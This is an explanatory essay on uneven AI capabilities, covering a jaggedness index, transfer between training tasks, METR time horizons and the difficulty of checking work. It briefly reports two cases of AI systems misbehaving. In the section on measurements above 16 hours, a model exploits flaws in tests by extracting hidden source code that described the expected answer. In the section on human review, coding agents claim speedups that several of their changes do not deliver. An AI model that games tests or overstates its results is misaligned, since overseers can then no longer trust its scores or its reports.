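It is hard to measure people and AI models on a single capability index. Most people can solve the coloured-grid puzzles of ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning, but do little better than chance on GPQA. Many models of 2024 and 2025 showed the opposite pattern. On a single index, the person or model with the higher score would have to do better on both tests.

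Using several axes removes the contradiction but requires more data. People and models have taken few of the same tests, so very different arrangements of the axes can fit the scores equally well. Analysts have to add assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as average people at everything, and these assumptions can affect when AI appears to overtake people.

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a simpler comparison. The Google DeepMind researchers express a model's score on each test as the number of standard deviations above or below the human average:

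*z*ᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *μ*ᵢ) / *σ*ᵢ

The model's score is *x*ᵢ, and *μ*ᵢ and *σ*ᵢ are the average and standard deviation among people. To stop one extreme result from dominating, they cap *z*ᵢ at a limit such as 3 in either direction. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of these values over *N* tests:

*J* = √((1/*N*) Σ(*z*ᵢ − *z̄*)²)

An index of 0 means the model is equally far above or below people on every test. The researchers illustrate the index with the first version of ARC-AGI and AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with 15 questions.

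| Model | AIME score | *z* | ARC-AGI-1 score | *z* | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 0.91 |

By this measure, Google's model became smoother from one version to the next. Morris and colleagues present the example only to illustrate the method, and it is weak evidence for anything more. With two tests, *J* is half the difference between the two *z* values, so replacing either test could reverse the result. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also already close to full marks on AIME and had much more room to improve on ARC-AGI, so almost any general improvement would have narrowed the difference.

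The tests' maximum scores also affect the index. A model with perfect scores on both would still have a *J* of about 0.47, because full marks are 2.5 standard deviations above the human average on AIME but only 1.6 on ARC-AGI. With harder tests, the index can instead understate unevenness, because it caps scores at three standard deviations above the human average. A model above that cap on every test would have an index of 0, however much its scores varied.

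A useful trend would need many tests, chosen in advance to represent the work people do, all with room for improvement. Even then, the index could fall because a model improved on tests where it was already slightly ahead of people, while its worst gap remained. The lowest *z* values in the profile are more informative about the last tasks than the average spread is.

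## Whether training on one kind of task improves others

Models that score well in mathematics may also score well in law because one ability helps with both, or because their developers worked to improve both. A training experiment can separate these explanations. Researchers train a model on task A, keep task B out of the training, and measure the model's score on B before and after. If that score rises, the training on A is probably the cause.

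One way to compare such experiments is to calculate how much of the benefit of direct training the model gets without it. Let *S*₀ be the score on B before training, *S*ᴬ the score on B after training on A, and *S*ᴮ the score on B after training on B itself. Then

transfer share = (*S*ᴬ − *S*₀) / (*S*ᴮ − *S*₀)

A share of 100% means that training on A helped with B as much as training on B itself did. A negative share means that training on A made performance on B worse.

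Most of these experiments use one of two training methods. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to reproduce worked solutions, usually written by people or a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, it learns from its own attempts, usually on *checkable tasks*, whose results a program can score.

### From mathematics to other subjects

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model from Alibaba, on mathematics alone. They trained one copy with reinforcement learning and another to imitate a larger model's solutions. The table gives their scores in percent.

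| Test | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Doctoral-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Medical exam questions | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics improved programming by about 11 points. This is *near transfer*, because programming resembles mathematics. *Far transfer*, to tasks less like mathematics, was uneven. Planning improved by 55 points, but instruction following hardly changed.

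The planning result is less impressive than it looks. Supervised fine-tuning raised the planning score even more, although it damaged several of the model's other abilities. The original model may already have been able to plan but failed to give its answers in the format the test required.

Supervised fine-tuning also caused the largest losses. The fine-tuned copy became much worse at following instructions, and its word choice changed more than that of the copy trained with reinforcement learning, even on tasks unrelated to mathematics. Huan and colleagues think reinforcement learning does less damage because it builds on what the model already writes. They also tested more than 20 published reasoning models and found that most that did well in mathematics had not improved in other fields.

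Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, measured transfer between mathematics and chat in both directions. They used reinforcement learning to train one copy of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 mathematics problems and another on 5,000 everyday chat requests. No program can check a chat reply, so a separate model, trained on human preferences, scored the replies.

Training on mathematics raised the score on short programming exercises from 58.5% to 82.9%. It also raised the win rate on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's replies to everyday requests with another model's, from 4.3% to 29.9%. Training on chat raised that win rate to 61.2%, so training on mathematics produced 45% of the gain that training on chat did. On a second chat test, this transfer share was 71%.

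In the other direction, chat training raised the score on a mathematics test from 71.6% to 79.2%, while mathematics training raised it to 79.8%. Chat training therefore produced 93% of the gain from mathematics training, although the chat requests covered many subjects and may have included some mathematics.

### Existing abilities and new ones

Training on chat may have led the model to use mathematics it had already learned from internet text, rather than teaching it any. If so, the 93% transfer share is weaker evidence than it seems that different tasks depend on the same ability.

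There is evidence that training on one kind of task improves others. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier experiments in which Qwen models got better at mathematics even when the rewards were random. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so the models must have had the ability already. Training with uninformative rewards doesn't always help. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026), a model's accuracy on synthetic reasoning problems was 34% before training and 32% to 37% after training with rewards that ignored correctness.

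To test transfer between six fields, Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on 3,000 examples from one field at a time. Mathematics, programming and science improved when the model trained on other fields. Logic puzzles, questions about tables, and predicting what a program will output improved mainly when the model trained on those tasks. The pattern was very similar for models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the first three fields are common in the text the models learned from and the other three are rarer.

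The benefit also depended on difficulty. Training on other fields helped with easy programming exercises, but much less with harder ones and hardly at all with the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI.

The clearest failure of transfer was on zebra puzzles, in which a list of clues determines the position of each item in a grid. Three 7-billion-weight models trained by other groups, mostly on mathematics and science, scored 1% or less. A model trained from the same base on all six fields, including zebra puzzles, scored 39%. Because the test gives partial credit, scores so close to zero may partly be due to answers in the wrong format.

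These results suggest that transfer is strongest where models already know a lot. The tasks AI has yet to master probably include many that are rare in text, such as handling complaints the way one particular firm does, so the high transfer shares for mathematics and programming are a poor guide to how much transfer to expect on those tasks.

Training on harder problems can also weaken transfer to other tasks. When Cheng and colleagues trained a model on only difficult mathematics problems instead of a mixture, its score rose by 6 points on AIME but fell by 9 points on short programming exercises.

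### From one environment to another

Much office work takes many steps, so researchers also train models in *environments*, simulated settings where an AI acts, sees the result and eventually receives a score.

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in one environment at a time and tested it in all five: an online shop, a search engine, a crafting game, a household and a grid world. Training raised the model's score by an average of 41 points in the environment it was trained in, but by only 3.4 points in the others, or about 8% as much.

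Skills carried over much better within one environment. Training only on easy shopping tasks raised the model's success rate on hard ones from 17% to 78%. The model had evidently learned how that shop worked, which helped little with household tasks.

The average gain across environments was small, but some individual changes were large. Training on search questions raised the shopping score from 29% to 47%, while training in the grid world cut it to 10%.

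Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), researchers at Meta and several universities, found in *Paying Less Generalization Tax* that training a model on one kind of task usually made it worse at others. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on household tasks, its success rate on those tasks rose by 47 points, but its success rate at online shopping fell from 34% to 15%. The model had learned to shop shortly beforehand, in only 20 training steps, so the skill may have been unusually easy to lose.

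Some of this loss was avoidable. When Liu and colleagues added irrelevant details to the household descriptions, such as the colour of a wall, the shopping score fell only to 24%. They also found that similar subject matter did not guarantee better transfer. In a simulated science laboratory, where the tasks resemble household ones, a model trained on household tasks did worse than one trained on a box-pushing puzzle, and both did worse than before training.

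A larger model trained in a more realistic environment showed better transfer. In *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained GLM 4.6, an open model with 357 billion weights, on 1,000 customer-support tasks at a fictional seller of computer parts. Its pass rate rose from 25.4% to 36.8% on new tasks at the same firm, and from 18.8% to 25.6% on Toolathlon, a set of 108 tasks that range from managing servers to grading coursework.

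This is probably the best evidence of far transfer to computer work, but it comes from a single training run. The researchers work for Surge AI, which supplies such environments, and they did not test whether a cruder simulation would have helped as much. The graders checked specific facts and rules, so the experiment provides little evidence about workplace judgement, such as deciding when to make an exception to a rule.

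Reports from AI developers conflict. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), reinforcement learning on programming and search alone did not improve performance on three tests of how well models use software tools, but training on a wide range of synthetic tasks did. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from Xiaomi, describes large-scale training on programming that also improved performance on other multi-step tasks, mathematics and general reasoning. The companies used different models and amounts of training, and either difference could explain the conflicting results.

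### Why developers buy so many environments

AI developers' spending is indirect evidence about transfer. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel describes job listings from Surge and Mercor, which supply developers with data from experts. The listings seek people to turn old documents into polished Word files, lawyers to write realistic securities filings, and consultants to produce sample market research. Patel estimates that each skill requires at least hundreds of experts, and says the industry earns billions of dollars a year.

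Developers pay for separate training on securities filings, document formatting and market research, which suggests that transfer is limited. If training on filings also taught a model the other two skills, developers would have little reason to pay for all three. Patel points out that an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language.

But developers might buy the same data even if transfer were good. If training on other fields gave a model 80% of the benefit of training on tax returns, a company with many customers in accounting could still profit from paying for the other 20%. Patel notes that developers can spread the cost of training over billions of uses, so even very inefficient training can be profitable.

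Small gains from many environments could also add up. In the experiment by Xi and colleagues, training in an environment improved the model's score there by 41 points and its score in each of the others by 3.4 points. If these gains added together, training in 12 other environments would help as much as training in the target environment. It would actually take more than 12, because the gains would overlap and no score can exceed 100%. Still, a large collection of environments can produce broad ability even if training in any one of them improves little else. The spending therefore shows that transfer is incomplete, but we can't tell from it how much transfer there is.

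### Newman's question

In his Epoch AI article on general capability, Greg Burnham quotes the software entrepreneur Steve Newman, who asked how far developers can get by "putting an insane number of things in distribution". A task is *in distribution* if it resembles the tasks a model trained on. Developers could succeed by training a model on nearly every task, or by training it on enough tasks that it can also handle the rest.

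Patel thinks the first route will work for much white-collar work, because many of the tasks that accountants and analysts do are common ones. He doubts it will work for jobs that bring problems unlike the training data every day. He includes software engineering in this group, and would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than when he wrote the essay.

The second route matters more for the last tasks, since many may be too rare for anyone to build an environment for each. The closest test so far is *RLVE* (2025), by Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, who built 400 environments that generate problems such as sorting numbers, solving Sudoku puzzles and finding integrals. They set aside 50 environments and trained models in varying numbers of the others, up to 256. Models trained in more environments did better in the 50 they had never seen.

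They then trained a 1.5-billion-weight model in all 400 environments. Its average score on six outside tests of mathematics, programming and logic rose by 3.4 points. Continuing the model's original training raised the average by only 0.5 points, despite using more than three times as much computing power. The variety of environments clearly helped, but the improvement was fairly small even with 400 of them.

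*EnvFactory* (2026) reports a similar trend for using software tools: scores rose as the number of training environments grew from 50 to 75 and then to 85. It describes the returns as diminishing because the first increase helped more. However, the first increase added 25 environments and the second added only ten, so constant returns would also produce a smaller second gain.

### An experiment that could decide between the two views

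A better test would use real kinds of work. Before training began, researchers would choose some fields to leave out, such as insurance claims and event planning. They would then train copies of a model on 10, 100 and 1,000 other fields. They would also train copies on the omitted fields, to learn what direct training could achieve.

Suppose the model starts at 20% success on the omitted fields, and training on them directly raises this to 80%. If training on more and more of the other fields instead raised success on the omitted ones to 25%, then 40%, then 70%, most of the remaining failures would seem to share causes that broad training can fix. If success rose only to 25%, then 28%, then 29%, developers would have to train for each field separately, as the long-tail view predicts.

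The omitted fields would need to include work that is rare in internet text and work that no program can grade. Otherwise, the experiment could again measure how well training brings out abilities the model already has. Even the first result would not settle the timing, because AI might become reliable in some fields years later than in others.

Existing studies are too small or too narrow to give either result. Zeng and colleagues had enough environments to measure a trend, but they used automatically graded puzzles and models with at most 7 billion weights. Mehta and colleagues trained a much larger model on realistic work, but at only one fictional firm.

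## How success falls with task length, and how this differs between domains

METR's time horizons are the best-known attempt to measure how far AI is from mastering a kind of work, at least for software. They measure a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to do it. Training experiments don't measure how far AI is from mastery, but they can show whether practice on one kind of work helps with another.

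### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. It used 170 tasks, mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four files, take people a few seconds. Speeding up a program that tests financial trading strategies takes them about eight hours.

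The researchers hired professionals with about five years' experience on average and timed more than 800 of their attempts. They defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. AI agents then tried each task about eight times, and a program scored the results.

For each AI, METR fits a logistic curve of the kind described earlier:

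*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

*P* is the chance of success, *t* is the task's length and *h* is the AI's 50% time horizon. The slope *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR puts its average at roughly 0.6 on these tasks, so each doubling of length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. An AI with a two-hour horizon would complete about 65% of one-hour tasks, 35% of four-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks.

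The people METR timed were new to the material, so they took longer than someone who knew it well. On METR's own software, contractors took five to 18 times as long to fix problems as the staff who maintained it. The AI agents' success rates matched what the contractors' times would predict. On that evidence, a two-hour horizon might correspond to only seven to 24 minutes of work by someone who already knows the software.

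### Horizons at higher success rates

Rearranging the formula gives the length of task an AI completes with any chosen probability *p*:

*t* = *h* × 2^(−ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))/*β*)

The 80% horizon is about one fifth of *h*, because ln(0.8/0.2) is 1.39 and dividing that by 0.6 gives 2.3 doublings. Kwa and colleagues similarly found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. For 99% success, the same calculation gives 7.7 doublings, or about 1/200 of *h*. An AI with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have a 99% horizon of about five minutes.

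METR does not measure the 99% level, so the five-minute figure is an extrapolation. METR explains that measuring it would take many more tasks, all of them very short. A few faulty tasks could also distort the result, because at that level even one failure in a hundred matters.

The answer depends heavily on the choice of curve. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, proposed a simpler one:

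*P* = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

This curve, which also describes radioactive decay, assumes that the AI is equally likely to fail in each minute of the task, counted in human working time. If it has a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The 99% horizon is about one seventieth of *h*, so if *h* is 16 hours, it is about 14 minutes.

By February 2026, Ord no longer thought that AI agents fail at a constant rate during a task (*Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*). Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data, *P* = 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^*k*), where *P* is the chance of success, *t* is the task's length, and *h* is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. A *k* of 1 gives Ord's original model, and a *k* below 1 means that failure becomes less likely per minute as the task goes on. Hamilton found values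 of *k* around 0.6 for AI agents, all significantly below 1.

The table shows what the three curves imply for an AI with a 50% horizon of 16 hours.

| Success rate | Logistic, *β* = 0.6 | Constant failure rate | Falling failure rate, *k* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 5.2 hours | 2.4 hours |
| 90% | 76 minutes | 2.4 hours | 42 minutes |
| 99% | 5 minutes | 14 minutes | 50 seconds |

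The logistic curve fitted METR's data slightly better than Hamilton's curve did, but Ord slightly prefers Hamilton's because he finds it more plausible in principle. He calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

These differences affect when AI is predicted to master a task, because the date depends on the success rate required. METR estimated in January 2026 that horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that pace, going from 50% to 99% success on tasks of a given length would take about 2.7 years under the logistic curve and about 2.2 years under the constant-rate curve.

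Many jobs don't require 99% reliability, and people don't always achieve it. In METR's data, 286 of the 558 human attempts at the longer tasks succeeded. But Epoch AI points out that some people lacked the right expertise or got bored, and that METR's payments encouraged them to give up early. A competent employee would probably have done better, so the data don't give a clear human standard for reliability.

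### One missing ability or many causes of failure

Ord originally explained the decline by arguing that longer tasks contain more steps and every step must succeed, as in Coey's model. He suggested that AI agents are poor at recovering from mistakes. If so, a single missing capability, error recovery, could explain failures on long tasks of every kind. But an AI that fails for many unrelated reasons would produce the same curve.

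Suppose each cause of failure *i* occurs at a constant rate *λᵢ* per minute. The rates add up, so the 50% horizon is

*h* = ln 2 / (*λ*₁ + *λ*₂ + … + *λₙ*)

Removing a cause that accounts for half of the total failure rate doubles the horizon, while removing one that accounts for a tenth lengthens it by only 11%.

Kwa and colleagues sorted a sample of failures by cause. Of 31 failed attempts by a November 2023 version of GPT-4, 12 involved repeating an action that had already failed, 8 involved giving up too soon, 6 involved faulty reasoning, and 4 involved poor planning or choice of tools. Of 32 failed attempts by o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, only 2 involved repeating a failed action, while 16 involved giving up too soon.

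If GPT-4 had stopped repeating failed actions and nothing else had changed, its horizon would have grown by a factor of about 1.6 (31/19). *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of four minutes for GPT-4 and 40 minutes for o1, a tenfold increase, so other causes of failure must also have become rarer. The samples are small, and o1's failures came from harder tasks, but the comparison suggests that general progress reduced several kinds of failure at once.

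Some evidence also suggests that error recovery improves separately. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes experiments in which earlier mistakes made later ones more likely in models that answer without reasoning at length. But when Qwen3 reasoned first, its accuracy stayed fairly stable up to the hundredth turn.

People's success rates fall more slowly than AI's as tasks get longer. Hamilton estimated a *k* of 0.37 for people, compared with about 0.6 for AI. If a person and an AI had the same 50% horizon, the person would complete about 22% of tasks eight times longer than that, and the AI about 9%. This may be because people are better at rescuing a project that has gone wrong. However, Ord notes that combining results from people of different abilities would also make their success rate fall more slowly.

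Hamilton's estimates of *k* changed little as AI models improved. Longer horizons came mostly from a lower failure rate throughout the task, with little sign that the models' success rates were starting to fall with task length the way people's do. This fits a broad improvement better than models suddenly gaining one missing ability, though it doesn't rule out that happening in the future.

Splitting long jobs into short ones would not solve the problem either, because the pieces depend on each other and someone has to work out which piece caused a bad result. Epoch AI notes that if splitting worked, an AI able to do every one-second task could in principle run the whole economy.

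### Tasks of the same length are not equally hard

A 50% success rate could mean that an AI has an even chance on every task, or that it always solves half the tasks and never solves the others. METR examined GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a range that includes the model's 50% horizon. GPT-5 solved around a third of them every time, failed another third every time, and had mixed results on the rest.

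Chance alone would almost never produce this pattern. METR normally makes six attempts at each task. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance on every attempt, it would get the same result all six times on only about 3% of tasks. It actually did so on around two-thirds. Something other than length must make some two-hour tasks much harder for GPT-5 than others.

The same is true of other models. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems and 228 tasks. If task length determined the chance of success, an AI would be expected to succeed every time or fail every time on about 60% of the tasks it tried. The actual figure was 83%.

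An AI with a low 99% horizon can therefore still be reliable on particular tasks. The logistic curve gives GPT-5 a 99% horizon of only about 40 seconds, yet it repeatedly solved some tasks that take people two hours. A firm that could identify those tasks in advance might safely delegate them to the AI. But six successes in six attempts are weak evidence of reliability, since an AI with a 61% chance of success on each attempt would achieve that about one time in 20.

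Nguyen and Fithian also found that between two and 30 minutes, a task's length only weakly predicts how hard it is for AI. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This affects the horizons of individual models more than the overall trend. When Nguyen and Fithian estimated the models' ability directly and rescaled it, the results almost exactly matched METR's chart. They warn that the relationship between length and difficulty could change again for tasks longer than those METR has tested.

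The slope *β* gives a rough upper limit on how far apart in time AI might master tasks of the same length. This limit assumes that luck plays no part and that each task becomes solvable once the AI is good enough. With *β* = 0.6, the AI's horizon would have to double 7.3 times for the AI to go from solving 10% of those tasks to 90%. At one doubling every 131 days, that would take about 2.6 years. Luck does play some part, so the true figure is probably lower. However, these are all technical computer tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR found that messier tasks of the same length are harder.

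### Horizons in other kinds of work

The estimate that visual computer use lags two years behind software, mathematics and science questions comes from METR's July 2025 study of nine benchmarks. For benchmarks that published only an overall score, METR assumed a *β* of 0.6 and calculated which horizon would produce that score. This method can be quite inaccurate, and the estimate for visual computer use came from a single benchmark, OSWorld.

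Computer use was improving about as fast as the leading fields, so a common cause, such as better general models or rising investment, may have driven progress in all of them. This supports the view that AI's abilities improve together, but computer use's lag behind those fields is evidence against AI mastering different kinds of work at nearly the same time.

One missing ability, clicking accurately, might explain some of the lag in computer use, but probably not all of it. OSWorld reports inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of the failures sampled, often after the AI had planned the right steps, so better clicking could have raised scores quickly. But AI did about equally badly on WebArena, where it could read a web page's underlying structure instead of looking at the screen.

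Tesla's driver-assistance software improved more slowly. METR counted an hour of driving without the driver taking over as success at a one-hour task. By that measure, the horizon doubled about every 20 months, compared with every three months in competition mathematics. At those rates, a thousandfold increase would take two and a half years in mathematics and almost 17 in driving, and the gap between the fields would widen over time, as the long-tail view predicts. However, the data came from Tesla drivers, and METR thought that Waymo, a rival that operates driverless taxis, was probably far ahead.

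Some fields were far ahead of software. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Tamay Besiroglu that chess programs of the early 1990s already had horizons of hours or days. In other fields, task length is a poor measure of difficulty. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes, and still 67.4% of those about videos lasting 30 to 60 minutes. Answering a question about a longer video doesn't necessarily take more steps, so METR left video out of its main comparison. Nguyen and Fithian cite a study by Mertens and colleagues in which the time a task takes humans was also a poor predictor of AI's success across a wide range of paid work.

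It is unclear whether computer use has since caught up with software. In 2025 the leading system scored 42.5% on OSWorld, compared with about 73% for people, and Epoch AI expected AI to exceed 85% by the end of that year. But people take a median of about 112 seconds to complete an OSWorld task, so an AI could match people on OSWorld and still fail at an afternoon's work in an unfamiliar program. Showing that the two fields had converged would require much longer computer-use tasks with measured human completion times.

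METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. If the longest horizon were 1,000 times the shortest and all horizons doubled every 131 days, the last field would reach any given level about 3.6 years after the first. The real range could be wider than the range measured on benchmarks. Benchmark tasks are usually easy to run and score, which also makes them easy to train on, and researchers may build benchmarks in fields where they expect progress soon.

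### Measurements above 16 hours

METR's software tasks are nearly too easy to measure the best models. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set. METR can set an upper limit on a model's horizon only if the model fails some tasks, and few of the tasks are hard enough. In the January version, 31 of the 228 tasks had human times of eight hours or more. METR had measured only five of those times, and the rest were estimates.

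Lee describes how uncertain METR's estimates have become. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, with a confidence interval of five to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told him that adding or removing a single task could move an estimate of 14 and a half hours to something like eight or 20. Longer tasks would help, but METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000.

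Cheating also makes the strongest models harder to measure. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found that its time horizon depended heavily on how the researchers treated attempts to exploit flaws in the tests. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

METR has also begun to use other kinds of test. In September, METR (2026) assessed Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a version of a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's latest measurements in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on MIT Technology Review, the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were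 still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at work requiring judgment than at programming. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

#### Results from real work at OpenAI

OpenAI has published success rates for coding agents that its researchers use. The Russian technology site iXBT reported them in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in the latest figures. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

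Fitting METR's formula to the middle of each range gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in the latest figures. The slope falls from about 0.7 to 0.5, close to METR's 0.6. The calculation is rough because it uses two points, but it puts the horizon on real work well below the 12 hours METR estimated for a model released in February.

The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this difference is growing. He finds that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations from METR's chart implied. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have given the agents different tasks as the models improved. If those tasks were harder, the figures would understate the models' progress.

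Success also varied greatly with the type of work. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 72% at answering technical questions, but only 29% at building environments for training and testing models and 25% at writing code for the systems that run models. On a curve with *β* = 0.6, making a task about 16 times longer lowers success from 79% to 25%. Some of these kinds of work may involve longer tasks than others, but length would have to differ by that much to explain the whole gap.

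## Task features other than length that make work harder for AI

Toner lists five task features other than length that could keep AI's abilities uneven: how easily someone can verify the result, whether the necessary context fits in a model's input, whether anyone is trying to make the AI fail, how physical the work is, and how much it depends on relationships. Kwa and colleagues write that in real work, unlike in most of METR's test tasks, a single mistake often has serious consequences and the surroundings often change on their own.

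### Work that is hard to check

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt a model makes, so grading has to be fast. When METR's staff reviewed AI-written fixes to their own software, each review took about 3.5 minutes. At that speed, a million reviews would take about 58,000 hours, or 29 years of full-time work.

The grading also has to be accurate. If the grader misjudges the same fraction *e* of good and bad attempts, good attempts pass with probability 1 − *e* and bad ones with probability *e*, so their average rewards differ by 1 − 2*e*. That difference is 0.8 at a 10% error rate and 0.2 at a 40% error rate. Telling good attempts from bad ones with the same confidence takes about 40 times as many gradings at the higher rate. This assumes the errors are random. If the grader consistently favours long answers, more training will teach the model to write long answers.

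In a July 2025 essay, the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to the ease of verifying solutions to it. He considers a task easy to verify if people agree on what a good solution is and can check solutions quickly, in large numbers, with little error and on a graded scale. He expects AI to solve every solvable task that is easy to verify. People can make a task easier to verify by preparing for it, for instance by writing tests for a program before writing the program.

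AI's rapid progress in mathematics and programming fits Wei's rule, but he doesn't provide the scale of verifiability needed to test his claim of proportionality. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), a staff member describes asking Claude Opus 4.5 to write a newsletter article. After about forty comments, the draft still had so many small errors that he preferred to start again. He thinks AI companies struggle to improve writing partly because it is hard to score. He also notes that the United States has about 1.7 million software engineering jobs with median pay of $133,000, compared with about 350,000 writing jobs at roughly $70,000. The software jobs therefore pay about nine times as much in total, which gives companies a reason to work on programming first and may also explain AI's rapid progress there.

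Some checkable tasks, such as reading clocks, also remain hard, although Wei could reply that developers haven't trained models much on them. In a harder example, *BulkPR-Bench* (2026), models must choose a large set of compatible *pull requests*, or proposed changes to shared code, and put them in an order that works. A program can check the result, but only 8 of 324 runs were completely correct.

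### Comparing automated tests with human review

Researchers can measure the effect of checkability in software by grading the same work with automated tests and by reading it. For METR's *Research Update*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. The model passed the developers' tests 38% of the time, but when METR's researchers read one submission for each of 15 tasks, they judged none good enough to merge.

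Four of the 15 had passed all the tests. None of the four included adequate tests of its own code, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make such a submission acceptable, about a third of the time the original work took. However, the projects have unusually high standards, and the reviewers were not their maintainers (the people who decide which changes to accept).

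METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) corrected some of these weaknesses. Four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes to three projects, and human-written changes that the projects had already merged, without knowing which were which. They accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR divided the AI models' acceptance rates by 68%. The adjusted rates were still about 24 percentage points below the models' test scores on average.

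The acceptance rate also rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test score. But when METR counted only models that led the field on release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The study is therefore good evidence of a gap between tests and review, but only weak evidence that the gap is widening. The models also had no chance to respond to reviewers' comments, whereas human developers usually do.

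The newest model in that study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a benchmark for later models, built with more than 20 maintainers who spent about 40 hours on each task. To pass, a solution must meet every requirement a maintainer would insist on before merging it. The best model at the benchmark's launch in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8, scored about 13% on the hardest 50 tasks, according to the newsletter Latent Space.

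By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had scored 54.6 on the 100-task set of a revised version of the benchmark, according to LLM Reference. That set includes easier tasks, and the score combines test results with code quality, so maintainers would not necessarily merge 54.6% of the solutions. Cognition, which runs the evaluation, also sells coding agents. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* labels the benchmark "Not enough info".

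Newer models can pass more tests without improving every aspect of their code. Orlanski reports that on SlopCodeBench, where agents repeatedly extend their own programs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the core tests at 35.5% of stages and Claude Opus 4.6 at 53.8%. The newer model's code was better structured but wordier.

Outside these experiments, projects accept most of the changes they receive from some AI agents. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) estimates that a Claude pull request has an 84.3% chance of being merged. This rate should be higher than METR's because developers choose which jobs to give the agent and can correct its work before submitting it.

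Reviewers also miss faults that measurement would reveal. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged changes in which agents claimed to have made a program faster. Only 18 produced the claimed improvement, and nine made no significant difference or slowed the program down.

### Training with written rubrics

Developers can extend reinforcement learning to work that is harder to check by using a *rubric*, a list of specific requirements that a language model marks one by one. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI used a language model to write rubrics for medical and scientific questions, then used the resulting scores to train a small model. On HealthBench, a test of conversations about health, the small model scored up to about 30% higher than one trained with a single overall mark for each answer.

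This shows that training can work without an automatic test of correctness. But HealthBench also grades answers with rubrics, so the result is weaker evidence that the advice would help patients. The rubrics worked better when the model writing them could see a reference answer, so someone still had to know what a good answer looked like.

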